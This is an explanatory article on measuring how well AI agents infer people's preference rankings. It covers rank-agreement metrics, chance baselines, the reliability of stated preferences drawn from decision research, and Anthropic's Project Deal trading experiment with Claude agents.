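The simplest measure is whether the agent ranked the person's favourite option first. Top-k overlap extends this to the k best options by counting how many appear in both top-k lists and dividing by k. Random guessing scores k/n on average, where n is the total number of options. Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top k and gives no credit for an option ranked just below the cutoff.

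Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cutoff by combining the overlap at every depth, as Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. If A_d is the top-d overlap,

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A_d p^d

The sum runs over all depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The parameter p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. With p = 0.5, the overlap at depth 1 gets half the total weight, depth 2 gets a quarter, depth 3 gets an eighth, and so on. For A B D E C, the overlaps at the first four depths are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. From depth 5 on, the overlap is 1 because both lists contain the same five books. The score is 0.94.

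Another option is a top-weighted version of tau, called τ_ap. For each place from the second down, it takes the share of the books above that place that really belong above the book there. Averaging these shares, doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives a score that is zero on average for random orders. These are the scores of three predictions for the same reader:

| Agent's ranking | Pair agreement | τ | ρ | Favourite first? | Top-two overlap | RBO (p = 0.5) | τ_ap |
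| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B A C E D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | no | 100% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| A B D E C | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes | 100% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| C A B D E | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | no | 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Random order, on average | 50% | 0 | 0 | 20% of the time | 40% | 0.39 | 0 |

The ranking that starts with her third choice scores slightly below random guessing on RBO, even though it has four-fifths of the pairs right.

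RBO scores are easy to misread on short lists. With ten books and p = 0.9, a random order averages 0.65, partly because both lists contain the same ten books. An agent that scores 0.65 is therefore doing no better than chance. RBO is more useful when the two lists share only some of their options, such as when a reader and her agent each pick five books from a large catalogue. Tau can't compare such lists without further assumptions.

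Recommendation researchers often use another top-weighted measure, NDCG@10. Each good item in the first ten places adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to a total, so first place adds 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Dividing this total by the highest possible total gives the score. Cruz and colleagues used NDCG@10 in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* to compare collaborative filtering with GPT-5, which worked only from item descriptions and users' past reviews. To match GPT-5, collaborative filtering needed between 300,000 and 1 million recorded interactions on data from the book review site Goodreads, and between 800,000 and 10 million on data from Amazon.

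### What to do with ties

Suppose a reader puts A first, B and C level, and D last, and her agent predicts A B C D. Five of the six pairs are right, and the sixth has no recorded answer. An experimenter can handle it in at least three ways:

| Treatment of the tied pair | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| count it as half right | 5.5 / 6 | 92% pair agreement |
| leave it out | 5 / 5 | 100% pair agreement |
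| correct tau for ties (tau-b) | 5 / √(5 × 6) | τ_b = 0.91 |

The general formula for tau-b, as in StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, is

τ_b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

Giving a tied pair half credit produces the average score over all the ways of breaking the ties. The corresponding version of tau is tau-a, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Corsi and Urbano recount that statisticians designed tau-a for scoring a ranking against a reference and tau-b for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. The reader's ranking is the reference here, so tau-a is the natural choice if her tie means she doesn't know which book she prefers. If she likes the two books equally, neither order is wrong and leaving the pair out makes more sense.

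Leaving out the agent's ties is riskier. An agent that decided one pair correctly and tied the other 44 would score 100%, but 51% with half credit for ties. An experimenter who lets agents abstain should therefore also report how many pairs the agents decided.

For rho, tied options usually share the average of the places they occupy. *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values* (Chastek and Rahman, 2005) gives an example in which three equal scores occupy places 4, 5 and 6, so each gets rank 5. The Σd² formula is not exact when there are ties, so researchers calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks instead. Top-k overlap can handle ties with fractions. If two books share second and third place, each counts as half a member of the top two.

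Breaking ties alphabetically in both rankings inflates the agreement score, because books tied in both automatically appear in the same order. Corsi and Urbano found this kind of inflation in search results, where programs often break ties by document ID. In a yearly evaluation of search systems between 2009 and 2014, an average of 77% of the systems produced ties.

### What 61% means for one person

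Anthropic's 61%, or about 27 of 45 pairs, corresponds to a tau of 0.22 if there are no ties. Kendall (1938, *A new measure of rank correlation*) judged such numbers by comparing a ranking with every possible ranking of the same items and looking at the distribution of scores.

Chastek and Rahman describe a way to count orders by their number of reversed pairs, adding one item at a time, without writing out all 3,628,800 orders of ten books. Suppose someone builds a random order by inserting the books from the reader's favourite to her least favourite. Each new book belongs below those already placed, and each place higher reverses one more pair. Two books have one order with no reversed pairs and one order with one. The third book can add zero, one or two reversals, so three books have 1, 2, 2 and 1 orders with zero, one, two and three reversals. Four books have 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1 orders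 with zero to six reversals. For ten books, the same method gives 690,778 orders, or 19%, with at least 28 pairs right.

An agent that guessed at random would thus do slightly better than the Project Swap average for about one person in five. For ten items, the usual 5% threshold is a tau of 0.467, or agreement on 33 of the 45 pairs (73%), according to the critical values in Abdi (2007), *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*.

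The same construction gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. The kth book adds between 0 and k − 1 reversals, each number equally likely regardless of how many the earlier books added. The variance of this number is (k² − 1)/12, and the variances for ten books add up to 31.25. The standard deviation is the square root of that total, which is 5.6 pairs, or 12.4 percentage points. Valz and McLeod derive the general formula the same way in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*.

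The number of heads in 45 coin tosses would vary much less, with a standard deviation of 3.4. It would reach 28 or more only about 7% of the time, whereas a random ranking gets 28 or more pairs right 19% of the time. Rankings vary more because their pairs aren't independent. If an agent puts A above B and B above C, it has to put A above C. If it wrongly puts her least favourite book first, that one mistake reverses nine pairs. For testing whether an agent beats chance, a ranking of ten books provides only about as much evidence as 16 independent pairs.

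### What it means for many people

Averaging over people removes much of this luck. If each agent guesses independently, the standard error of the average is 12.4 points divided by the square root of the number of people:

| People | Standard error | Chance that random orders average 61% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.4 points | 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 5.6 points | about 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 3.9 points | about 1 in 400 |
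| 25 | 2.5 points | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 points | practically zero |

Even with 25 participants, then, an average of 61% would be very strong evidence against random guessing. To find the margin of error around the 61%, a researcher should calculate one score per person and use the standard deviation of those scores. If that standard deviation is also about 12 points, 100 people give a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. Treating their 4,500 pairs as independent would give a margin of 1.4 points, which is too small.

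The table assumes that the agents guess independently. If they all return nearly the same order, everyone's score depends partly on whether that order happens to suit this group, and the average over 100 people can depend on luck almost as much as one person's score does.

Random variation this large also makes it hard to tell which agents are good. Even if every agent had the same underlying accuracy of 61%, scores of 50% and 73% would be common. A researcher who saw that range might wrongly conclude that some participants' preferences were much easier to infer than others'. One way to check is to have everyone rank a second list. If the same people's agents tend to do well on both lists, at least part of the difference is real.

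### Predicting strangers' choices

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much better than random guessing a model can do without any information about the people whose choices it predicts.

The researchers wrote 28 short life stories covering a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death, and they varied details such as income and age at death. In one, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. About 3,000 Americans each read six pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Roughly 2,200 of them did so again in a second survey, which repeated one pair from the first. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and had it choose between the same pairs. It couldn't have copied the results from its training data, because the researchers hadn't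 published them yet.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Choices matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | about 68% |
| the same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

Each story was about equally likely to be chosen overall, so the correlation is roughly the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. Pair agreement converts to tau in the same way, so 61% again corresponds to 0.22. Two strangers agree about life stories exactly as often as agents and their people agreed about books. The equal rates are a coincidence, but the strangers' result shows that shared taste alone can produce a score of that size.

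The figure for another person is the least certain of the four. Its standard error is about two percentage points, so GPT-5.4's lead of five to seven points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true lead could be considerably smaller or larger.

GPT-5.4 could beat another respondent at predicting a person's choices just by knowing what most people prefer. Suppose 71% of people choose the first of two stories. A model that always picks the first is right 71% of the time. Using a random person's answer as the prediction is right only 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 59% of the time, because that person may have unusual taste or may have answered carelessly. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate from the four correlations that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference for 86% of the pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 12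 points.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, money and long life. With both sets of information, the share of matches rose from about 66% to 68% when the model answered directly and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first.

The information did affect GPT-5.4's choices. The model changed roughly a fifth of them, compared with less than a tenth when the researchers repeated the original question, but the changes didn't make it more accurate overall. Likewise, an agent whose ranking changes after an interview may be no better at predicting the person's preferences than before, even if the new ranking looks more personal.

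### Baselines that show what the interview added

To find out how much an interview added to an agent's score, a researcher can have the same model make a generic ranking, with the same instructions but no transcript, and compare the two rankings' scores.

A popularity order can be built without a language model. It could come from sales or average ratings, but the other participants' rankings are usually a tougher baseline because they reflect the taste of the group being studied. The researcher must leave out the person whose ranking is the standard. If she were included in a group of five, her own answers would make up a fifth of the baseline and make it look more accurate than it is.

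A shuffle test compares each agent's ranking with the stated rankings of people it doesn't represent. Here is an invented example with three readers:

| | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking | Chloe's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's agent | **69%** | 56% | 53% |
| Ben's agent | 60% | **60%** | 58% |
| Chloe's agent | 56% | 60% | **53%** |

The agents average 61% for their own people and 57% for the others. Of the eleven points above chance, seven would come from what these readers have in common and four from what is specific to each. Ana's agent accounts for most of the four-point difference. Ben's agent scores as well for Ana as for Ben, and Chloe's agent scores better for both of the others than for Chloe.

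The test can also show whether a gap of four points might be luck. The researcher randomly reassigns the agents to the people many times and counts how often the average is at least as high as the real one. With three readers, there are only six possible assignments, and swapping Ben's and Chloe's agents raises the average to 62%. Two of the six, including the real assignment, therefore score at least as high as the real one, which is not good evidence that the chats helped. With 100 readers, a researcher could try 10,000 random assignments, and a real average above nearly all of them would be convincing.

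A positive shuffle test shows that the agents' rankings contain personal information, but we need to compare them with the generic ranking to see whether using that information made the agents more accurate. Suppose the generic ranking in the example scored 62%. The agents would have learned something about their own people, since they did better for them than for others, but they would have lost more accuracy by moving away from books that most readers like than they gained from what they learned.

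The result also depends on which people the researcher shuffles. If the participants include engineers who read science fiction and lawyers who read biographies, an agent could pass the test by inferring only the person's profession. Shuffling only among people with the same profession would show whether the agent had inferred anything beyond profession.

Comparing with a baseline usually takes more people than comparing with chance, so an experiment large enough to rule out random guessing can still be too small to show that the interview helped. Suppose the interview improves on the generic ranking's score by four points on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points across people. With 25 people, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the gain is 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 100 people, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the gain is 3.3 standard errors from zero.

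### A scoring protocol

A test of how well an agent infers a ranking could follow these steps:

1. Write down the main measure, the treatment of ties and the baselines before collecting any rankings. In the five-book example, B A C E D beats A B D E C on rho and loses on RBO, so someone who picks the measure afterwards can pick the winner.
2. Keep the books on the list out of the interview. If a reader brings one up anyway, leave it out of her score, which reduces ten books to nine and 45 pairs to 36. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the agent can repeat what she said.
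3. Have her rank the books before she sees the agent's answer, which might influence hers. Show her the books in random order and let her mark ties.
4. Give the agent the books in a different random order and run it several times. When it answered directly, GPT-5.4 had an order effect about five times as strong as people's in the life-story experiment, and in the opposite direction.
5. Score the agent, the generic ranking and the popularity order against the same people, and run the shuffle test. Calculate the gain over each baseline person by person, and base the margin of error on the number of people. Abdel Haq and colleagues did the equivalent for their correlations by redrawing whole respondents, with all their choices, 100,000 times.
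6. Report the spread of scores as well as the average, and how often the agent put the person's favourite first. Compare that with the generic ranking as well, which may do it much more often than random guessing if one book is a general favourite.

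## How far a person's stated ranking can serve as the standard

Pair agreement treats the person's own ranking as correct. If a reader puts one novel above another and her agent ranks them the other way around, the pair counts as an error by the agent, even if she misclicked or had never heard of either book. So some of the gap between 61% and 100% agreement could come from errors in the readers' rankings.

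### Four sources of error

A reader may be careless, for example by dragging a book to the wrong place in the list. She may find two books almost equally appealing but have to put one first. She may know too little about the books to tell which she would enjoy more. Or she may have formed a preference only while answering.

A reader's unfamiliarity with the books can affect a large share of the pairs. If she knows four of the ten books, only 6 of the 45 pairs compare two books she knows. Another 24 compare a familiar book with an unfamiliar one, and 15 compare two unfamiliar books. She can judge those 15 by little more than titles and authors' names, while the agent may have learned about the books from dozens of reviews. The agent could correctly predict which book she would like better after reading both and still be marked wrong. An experimenter can reduce the problem by giving every reader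 a short description of each book, or by asking which books she knows and scoring the pairs of familiar books separately.

An obvious way to look for errors is to have her rank the same books again a few weeks later. Retest agreement, the pair agreement between her two rankings, reveals some errors but not others:

| Source of error | What probably happens the second time | Does it lower retest agreement? |
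| --- | --- | --- |
| carelessness | she makes different mistakes | yes |
| near-ties | she breaks some of them the other way | yes |
| lack of knowledge | she makes the same guesses, unless she has learned about the books since | not much |
| preferences formed while answering | she forms similar ones if the question is the same | mainly if the question or the situation changes |

### Preference reversals

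The best-known evidence that a question can shape the answer comes from experiments with bets. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose a bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it.

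The participants chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) then put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. An agent that learned from their choices would rank the bets in those pairs in the opposite order from an agent that learned from their prices.

Near-ties between the bets don't explain why the students' prices sometimes contradicted their choices. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

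Lichtenstein and Slovic used a simple model to test whether carelessness could explain the reversals. In the model, a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and random mistakes sometimes reverse a choice or the order of two prices. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 in this experiment, and 0.315 and 0.270 in two others. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits, however many mistakes the students made. In almost all the reversals, students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Only 17% of the students ever did the opposite.

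In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times. Before they gave their final answers, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six students still put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safer one, and five did so some of the time.

In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer of two bets all three times. Yet he priced the riskier bet higher each time, at 500, 650 and then 550 points, compared with 400 for the safer one. Retesting only his choices, or only the order of his prices, would have shown a stable preference, even though the two gave opposite rankings.

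Answers like his can cost a person money. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

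### Preferences formed while answering

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up 13 objections to these reversals, including weak incentives and the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to address the objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered their real preferences with practice, or they may have learned to give matching answers because mismatched ones were penalized.

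Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most reversals to the change from choosing between bets to pricing them. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals in their experiment came from circular preferences. In most of the others, people overpriced the riskier bet. They chose a sum of money over the bet even though they had priced the bet higher than that sum. One explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollars someone could win. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

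Changing the question can reverse preferences even when there is no gamble. In another study Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

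Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex, important or unfamiliar. This probably happens less with novels than with road safety programmes, since most readers have chosen many books before. The researchers designed many of these bets and problems to produce reversals, so the reversal rates don't show how often people reverse their preferences in everyday choices.

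Whether a stated ranking is a reasonable standard for an agent depends on how the agent trades. It is reasonable for an agent that swaps books, because ranking and swapping both involve comparing one book with another. It is less suitable for an agent that bids money, which needs an estimate of what its person would pay. Someone who would rather read a slim paperback might still pay more for a large illustrated hardback.

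### Circular choices

A ranking also assumes that the person's choices can be put in order. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for choices that can't be ordered. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. The cards showed the chances as black sectors of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighboring gambles in the series, but the better chance between gambles that were far apart.

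Eight of 18 Harvard students showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Tversky then had those eight compare every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. These are some of the results for one student, with the gambles labelled A to E from the largest prize to the smallest:

| Pair | How often the student took the larger prize |
| --- | --- |
| A or B | 75% |
| B or C | 85% |
| C or D | 80% |
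| D or E | 85% |
| A or E | 15% |

Six of the eight had circular preferences of this kind, if the option they chose more often counts as the one they preferred. In a second experiment, 15 students whom Tversky had selected in a similar way chose between college applicants. About 31% of the groups of three applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation around a consistent order. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and a few denied them and asked to see the record.

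A sensible rule can produce the same pattern with books. Suppose a reader takes the better-reviewed of two novels unless it is more than 50 pages longer:

| Novel | Average review | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.0 | 300 |
| B | 4.2 | 340 |
| C | 4.4 | 380 |

She picks B over A and C over B, but A over C, because C is 80 pages longer than A. Any ranking she gives of all three must contradict at least one of these choices. An agent that knew her rule and predicted all three choices correctly would therefore match her ranking on at most two of the three pairs.

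### Orders that change from day to day

Critics of Tversky's conclusion point out that someone can have a consistent order every time they choose and still appear to have circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an adviser who always prefers the meeting place closest to where she is teaching that day:

| Day | Her order |
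| --- | --- |
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

A person can rank three places consistently on any given day and still make choices that form a cycle over many weeks, because her ranking changes from day to day. For example, she might choose the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

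Changing orders can't explain every pattern, though. If a person has some consistent order each time they choose, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Tversky's student took A over D 45% of the time and D over E 85% of the time, so by the same rule should have taken A over E at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the difference.

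When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data from all eight of Tversky's students, only one student broke the rule by a statistically significant margin. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices. Two sets of gambles had cash prizes, and a third had prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. One student broke the rule significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) raise a related objection in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, that Tversky's statistics didn't allow for each participant having a different true order.

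These results weaken the case that people's preferences are circular, but they don't show that anyone has a single stable ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also satisfy the rule, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is less than 1. Other researchers assume each person has one stable order and treat every departure from it as an error. Regenwetter and colleagues note that one such analysis found no support for circular preferences, but only by allowing error rates above 25% in some cases.

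An agent can predict changes in a person's ranking if they happen for a reason it can learn, but it can't predict random errors. The adviser's Monday and Wednesday rankings agree on only one pair out of three. An agent that had to give a single ranking for the whole week would average 56% at best, while an agent that was given her timetable could score 100%. A reader's ranking of books may also depend on whether she wants one for a train journey or for the last ten minutes before sleep, and an agent can ask her which.

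### How consistently people repeat their answers

Researchers who work on recommendation systems have measured consistency by having people rate the same things several times. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment with film trailers in which 35% of people rated consistently, about 50% used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) also had people rate trailers repeatedly, and reports that 27% were consistent and 49% gave three or more different responses. These shares depend on how many times each person rates a trailer, because every repeat is another chance to give a different answer.

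Such inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be, and recommendation researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". The limit is hard to convert into pair agreement because the effect of a change in rating depends on how far apart the two ratings are. If someone rates one trailer 5 and another 2, either rating can move by a point without changing their order. If the ratings are 4 and 3, a one-point change in either can produce a tie, and a one-point change in both can reverse the order.

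The life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues is a closer guide. People made the same choice 74% of the time after four weeks, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair. The stories were long and hard to compare, so readers might well be more consistent when ranking ten books. Park and colleagues' survey had a retest rate of about 80%, but this isn't directly comparable because the questions often had more than two possible answers.

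### Correcting a score for the reader's own errors

Assume, purely for illustration, that readers who ranked the ten books twice would agree with themselves on 85% of pairs. Assume also that each reader has one true order, that every stated pair has the same probability e of being wrong, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. The two rankings then agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong:

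0.85 = (1 − e)² + e²

The solution is e = (1 − √0.7)/2 ≈ 0.08, so about 8% of the stated pairs are wrong. An agent that reproduced every reader's true order would therefore score about 92%.

An agent with true accuracy a matches a stated pair when both the agent and the reader are right, or when both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the observed score is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Setting this to 0.61 gives

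a = (0.61 − e)/(1 − 2e) ≈ 0.63

On these assumptions, the agents in Project Swap were really right about 63% of the time. The readers' errors explain about 8 of the 39 points between 61% and a perfect score, so most of the gap comes from what the agents didn't know or didn't infer. Lower retest agreement changes the result:

| Retest agreement | Stated pairs that are wrong | Score of a perfect agent | True accuracy behind an observed 61% |
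| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 3% | 97% | 62% |
| 85% | 8% | 92% | 63% |
| 74%, as for the life stories | 15% | 85% | 66% |
| 62.5% | 25% | 75% | 72% |
| 55% | 34% | 66% | 85% |

Errors in the stated rankings could explain the whole gap only if retest agreement were about 52%, which would mean that readers ordered the books almost at random.

Abdel Haq and colleagues use the same kind of correction. They estimate that people behave as if they answer at random 30% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so 15% of all answers are wrong. After removing this noise, they estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer the more popular of two stories, although only 71% choose it. A generic ranking would therefore also score higher against error-free answers. If an interview improves on a generic ranking by 4 points and retest agreement is 85%, the true improvement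 is about 4.8 points.

People mostly change their minds about close pairs, so it is unrealistic to assume that every pair is equally error-prone. In the most extreme case, a reader with 85% retest agreement would always give the same answer on 70% of the pairs and answer at random on the other 30%. A perfect agent would then get all of the stable pairs and half of the random ones right, for a score of 85%, compared with 92% if every pair were equally error-prone. An agent that scored 61% would get 15 points from the random pairs and 46 from the stable pairs, so it would be right about 66% of the time when the reader had a real preference. With 85% retest agreement, the highest possible score is thus between 85% and 92%, depending on how concentrated the errors are.

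Retest agreement can be misleading. A reader who remembers her first ranking may repeat it, and one who knows little about the books may make the same guesses twice. Either would make the ranking look more reliable than it is. If a reader finishes two of the books between the rankings, her preferences may change, and the correction would wrongly count this as error. A gap of a few weeks is a compromise, because a longer gap reduces the effect of memory but gives preferences more time to change.

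Experimenters can also reduce the errors by having readers rank the books on three separate occasions and letting the majority decide each pair. If the errors are independent, a rate of 8% would fall to about 2%, and 15% to about 6%. Repeating the task doesn't correct a mistake that a reader makes every time.

### When the person sees the agent's answer first

Random errors usually lower an agent's score, but showing people the agent's prediction before they answer can raise it. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that users of recommendation systems shifted their ratings towards the predictions they saw. It also points out that these shifted ratings may be less useful for making recommendations to others.

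Even a moderate influence from the agent's ranking could be larger than the whole correction for noise. Suppose an agent would agree with a reader on 61% of pairs if she ranked the books alone. If she sees its ranking first and adopts its order on a quarter of the pairs they would have disagreed about, agreement rises by a quarter of 39 points, to about 71%, although the agent's inference is no better. A retest might not reveal the problem, because she could remember the agent's ranking. The experimenter therefore has to collect her ranking before she sees the agent's.

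The agent can also influence her during the interview. If it calls one of the ten books a masterpiece, it may change the ranking it has to predict.

### Other standards

An experimenter could instead compare the agent's ranking with what the reader chooses, how much she enjoys the books, or how she ranks them after more thought:

| Standard | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
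| a ranking given now | how she compares the books with what she knows today | she may know little about some of them |
| real choices | what she takes when it has consequences | they also depend on price, availability and attention |
| ratings after reading | how much she enjoyed each book | she has to read them all, and her mood and surroundings affect the ratings |
| a ranking after reflection | what she prefers with more information and time | whoever guides the reflection may influence the result |

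Real choices reveal only part of a person's ranking, though they seem the most natural standard for an agent that will choose for someone. If a reader takes one of ten books home, her choice shows at most that she prefers it to the other nine, which covers 9 of the 45 pairs. She may also have taken it because a friend was watching, or because she never noticed another book at the back of the table. Real stakes don't guarantee consistency either, since the students reversed their preferences even when playing for money.

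Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that choices aren't automatically better evidence than statements. Dangerous jobs often pay more, for example, but they also differ from safer jobs in other ways, so it's hard to tell from wages how much workers value safety. Someone who considers life priceless may still forget to fasten a seatbelt, and an agent that learned only from behaviour might conclude that this person doesn't mind the risk.

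Ratings given after reading avoid the problem of unfamiliar books, but they are slow to collect, since ten novels at eight hours each would take 80 hours. If readers can stop early, they will probably finish the books they like and leave the others unrated. Predicting enjoyment also differs from predicting choices. An agent might correctly expect a reader to love a novel she would never pick, and trade away the one she asked for. Whether this serves her well depends on whether she wanted the agent to follow her wishes or to surprise her.

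To get a ranking after reflection, the experimenter could give a reader a few pages of each book, let her compare them over several days and point out any choices that contradict each other. The reader might correct mistakes and learn what she was missing. However, Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people's preferences change as they make decisions, so the extra time could create preferences as well as reveal them. In the betting experiment, the students who changed their answers did so after the interviewer pressed them to, with increasingly direct comments for those who resisted. Their new answers were more consistent, but some students may have changed them just to end the conversation.

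An experimenter could randomly assign readers to different interviewers, or present the same information in different orders, to check whether either affects how readers rank the books. If so, the rankings would partly reflect the procedure, and an agent could lose points for failing to predict that effect.

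## Testing agents that act on inferred preferences

Even if a reader's stated ranking were free of errors, pair agreement would measure only how well an agent predicts that ranking. How much the reader benefits from delegating to the agent also depends on how much more she likes one book than another, what she already owns, prices, how well the agent bargains, and what other people have to offer.

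### A better ranking and a worse result

Suppose a reader would pay up to $30 for book A, $12 for B, $11 for C, $10 for D and $9 for E. One agent infers the ranking B A C D E, which reverses one of the ten pairs. Another infers A E D C B, which reverses six. Each agent then has to choose between two free books and takes the one it ranks higher. If it faces each of the ten pairs once, its mistakes cost her this much:

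| How the agent chooses | Pair agreement | Total loss | Average loss per choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B A C D E | 90% | $18 | $1.80 |
| A E D C B | 40% | $10 | $1.00 |
| at random | 50% on average | $44 on average | $4.40 |

One agent makes a single mistake, choosing a $12 book over a $30 one, which costs the person $18. Another makes six mistakes that cost $1 to $3 each. The second agent serves the person better because its mistakes cost less in total, even though it scores below chance on pair agreement.

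An agent with a perfect ranking can still buy the wrong book if it ignores prices and what the person already owns. If A costs $28 and B costs $5, buying A leaves her $2 better off and buying B leaves her $7 better off, so B is the better purchase even though she ranks A higher. If she already owns A, a second copy may be worth only its resale price. And if the seller wants $35 for A, which is worth $30 to her, buying it makes sense only if the agent can negotiate the price below $30.

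### Project Deal's four markets

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 with 69 people from its San Francisco office, and published the results in April 2026. After participants were interviewed for less than ten minutes, their agents posted listings on the company's Slack and haggled in ordinary language. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People then brought their belongings to the office and exchanged them.

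Three other markets ran at the same time, with the same people, interviews and goods:

| Market | Model behind each agent | Did people exchange the goods? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal probability | no |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal probability | no |
| D | Opus 4.5 | no |

Opus was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and Haiku its smallest. Random assignment in markets B and C made it possible to compare how the same person fared with each model:

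| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| deals per person | about 2 more |
| price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so these are noticeable differences. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

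The 69 participants made 186 deals, so on average each person bought 2.7 items and sold as many. At that rate, having Opus instead of Haiku would be worth about $14 per person in better prices. Anthropic notes that these estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

Better prices mostly move money from one participant to another, since a seller's extra $2.68 comes out of a buyer's budget. Prices measure bargaining skill, but they are weak evidence of whether people got things they wanted.

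Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to what sellers received. Sellers who gave this instruction received about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been chance.

### Did people notice which model they had?

After the trading, a survey showed participants their results from all four markets, without revealing which was real or how the markets differed. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Participants were 0.2 points more satisfied with deals by Opus on a seven-point scale, but neither difference was statistically significant.

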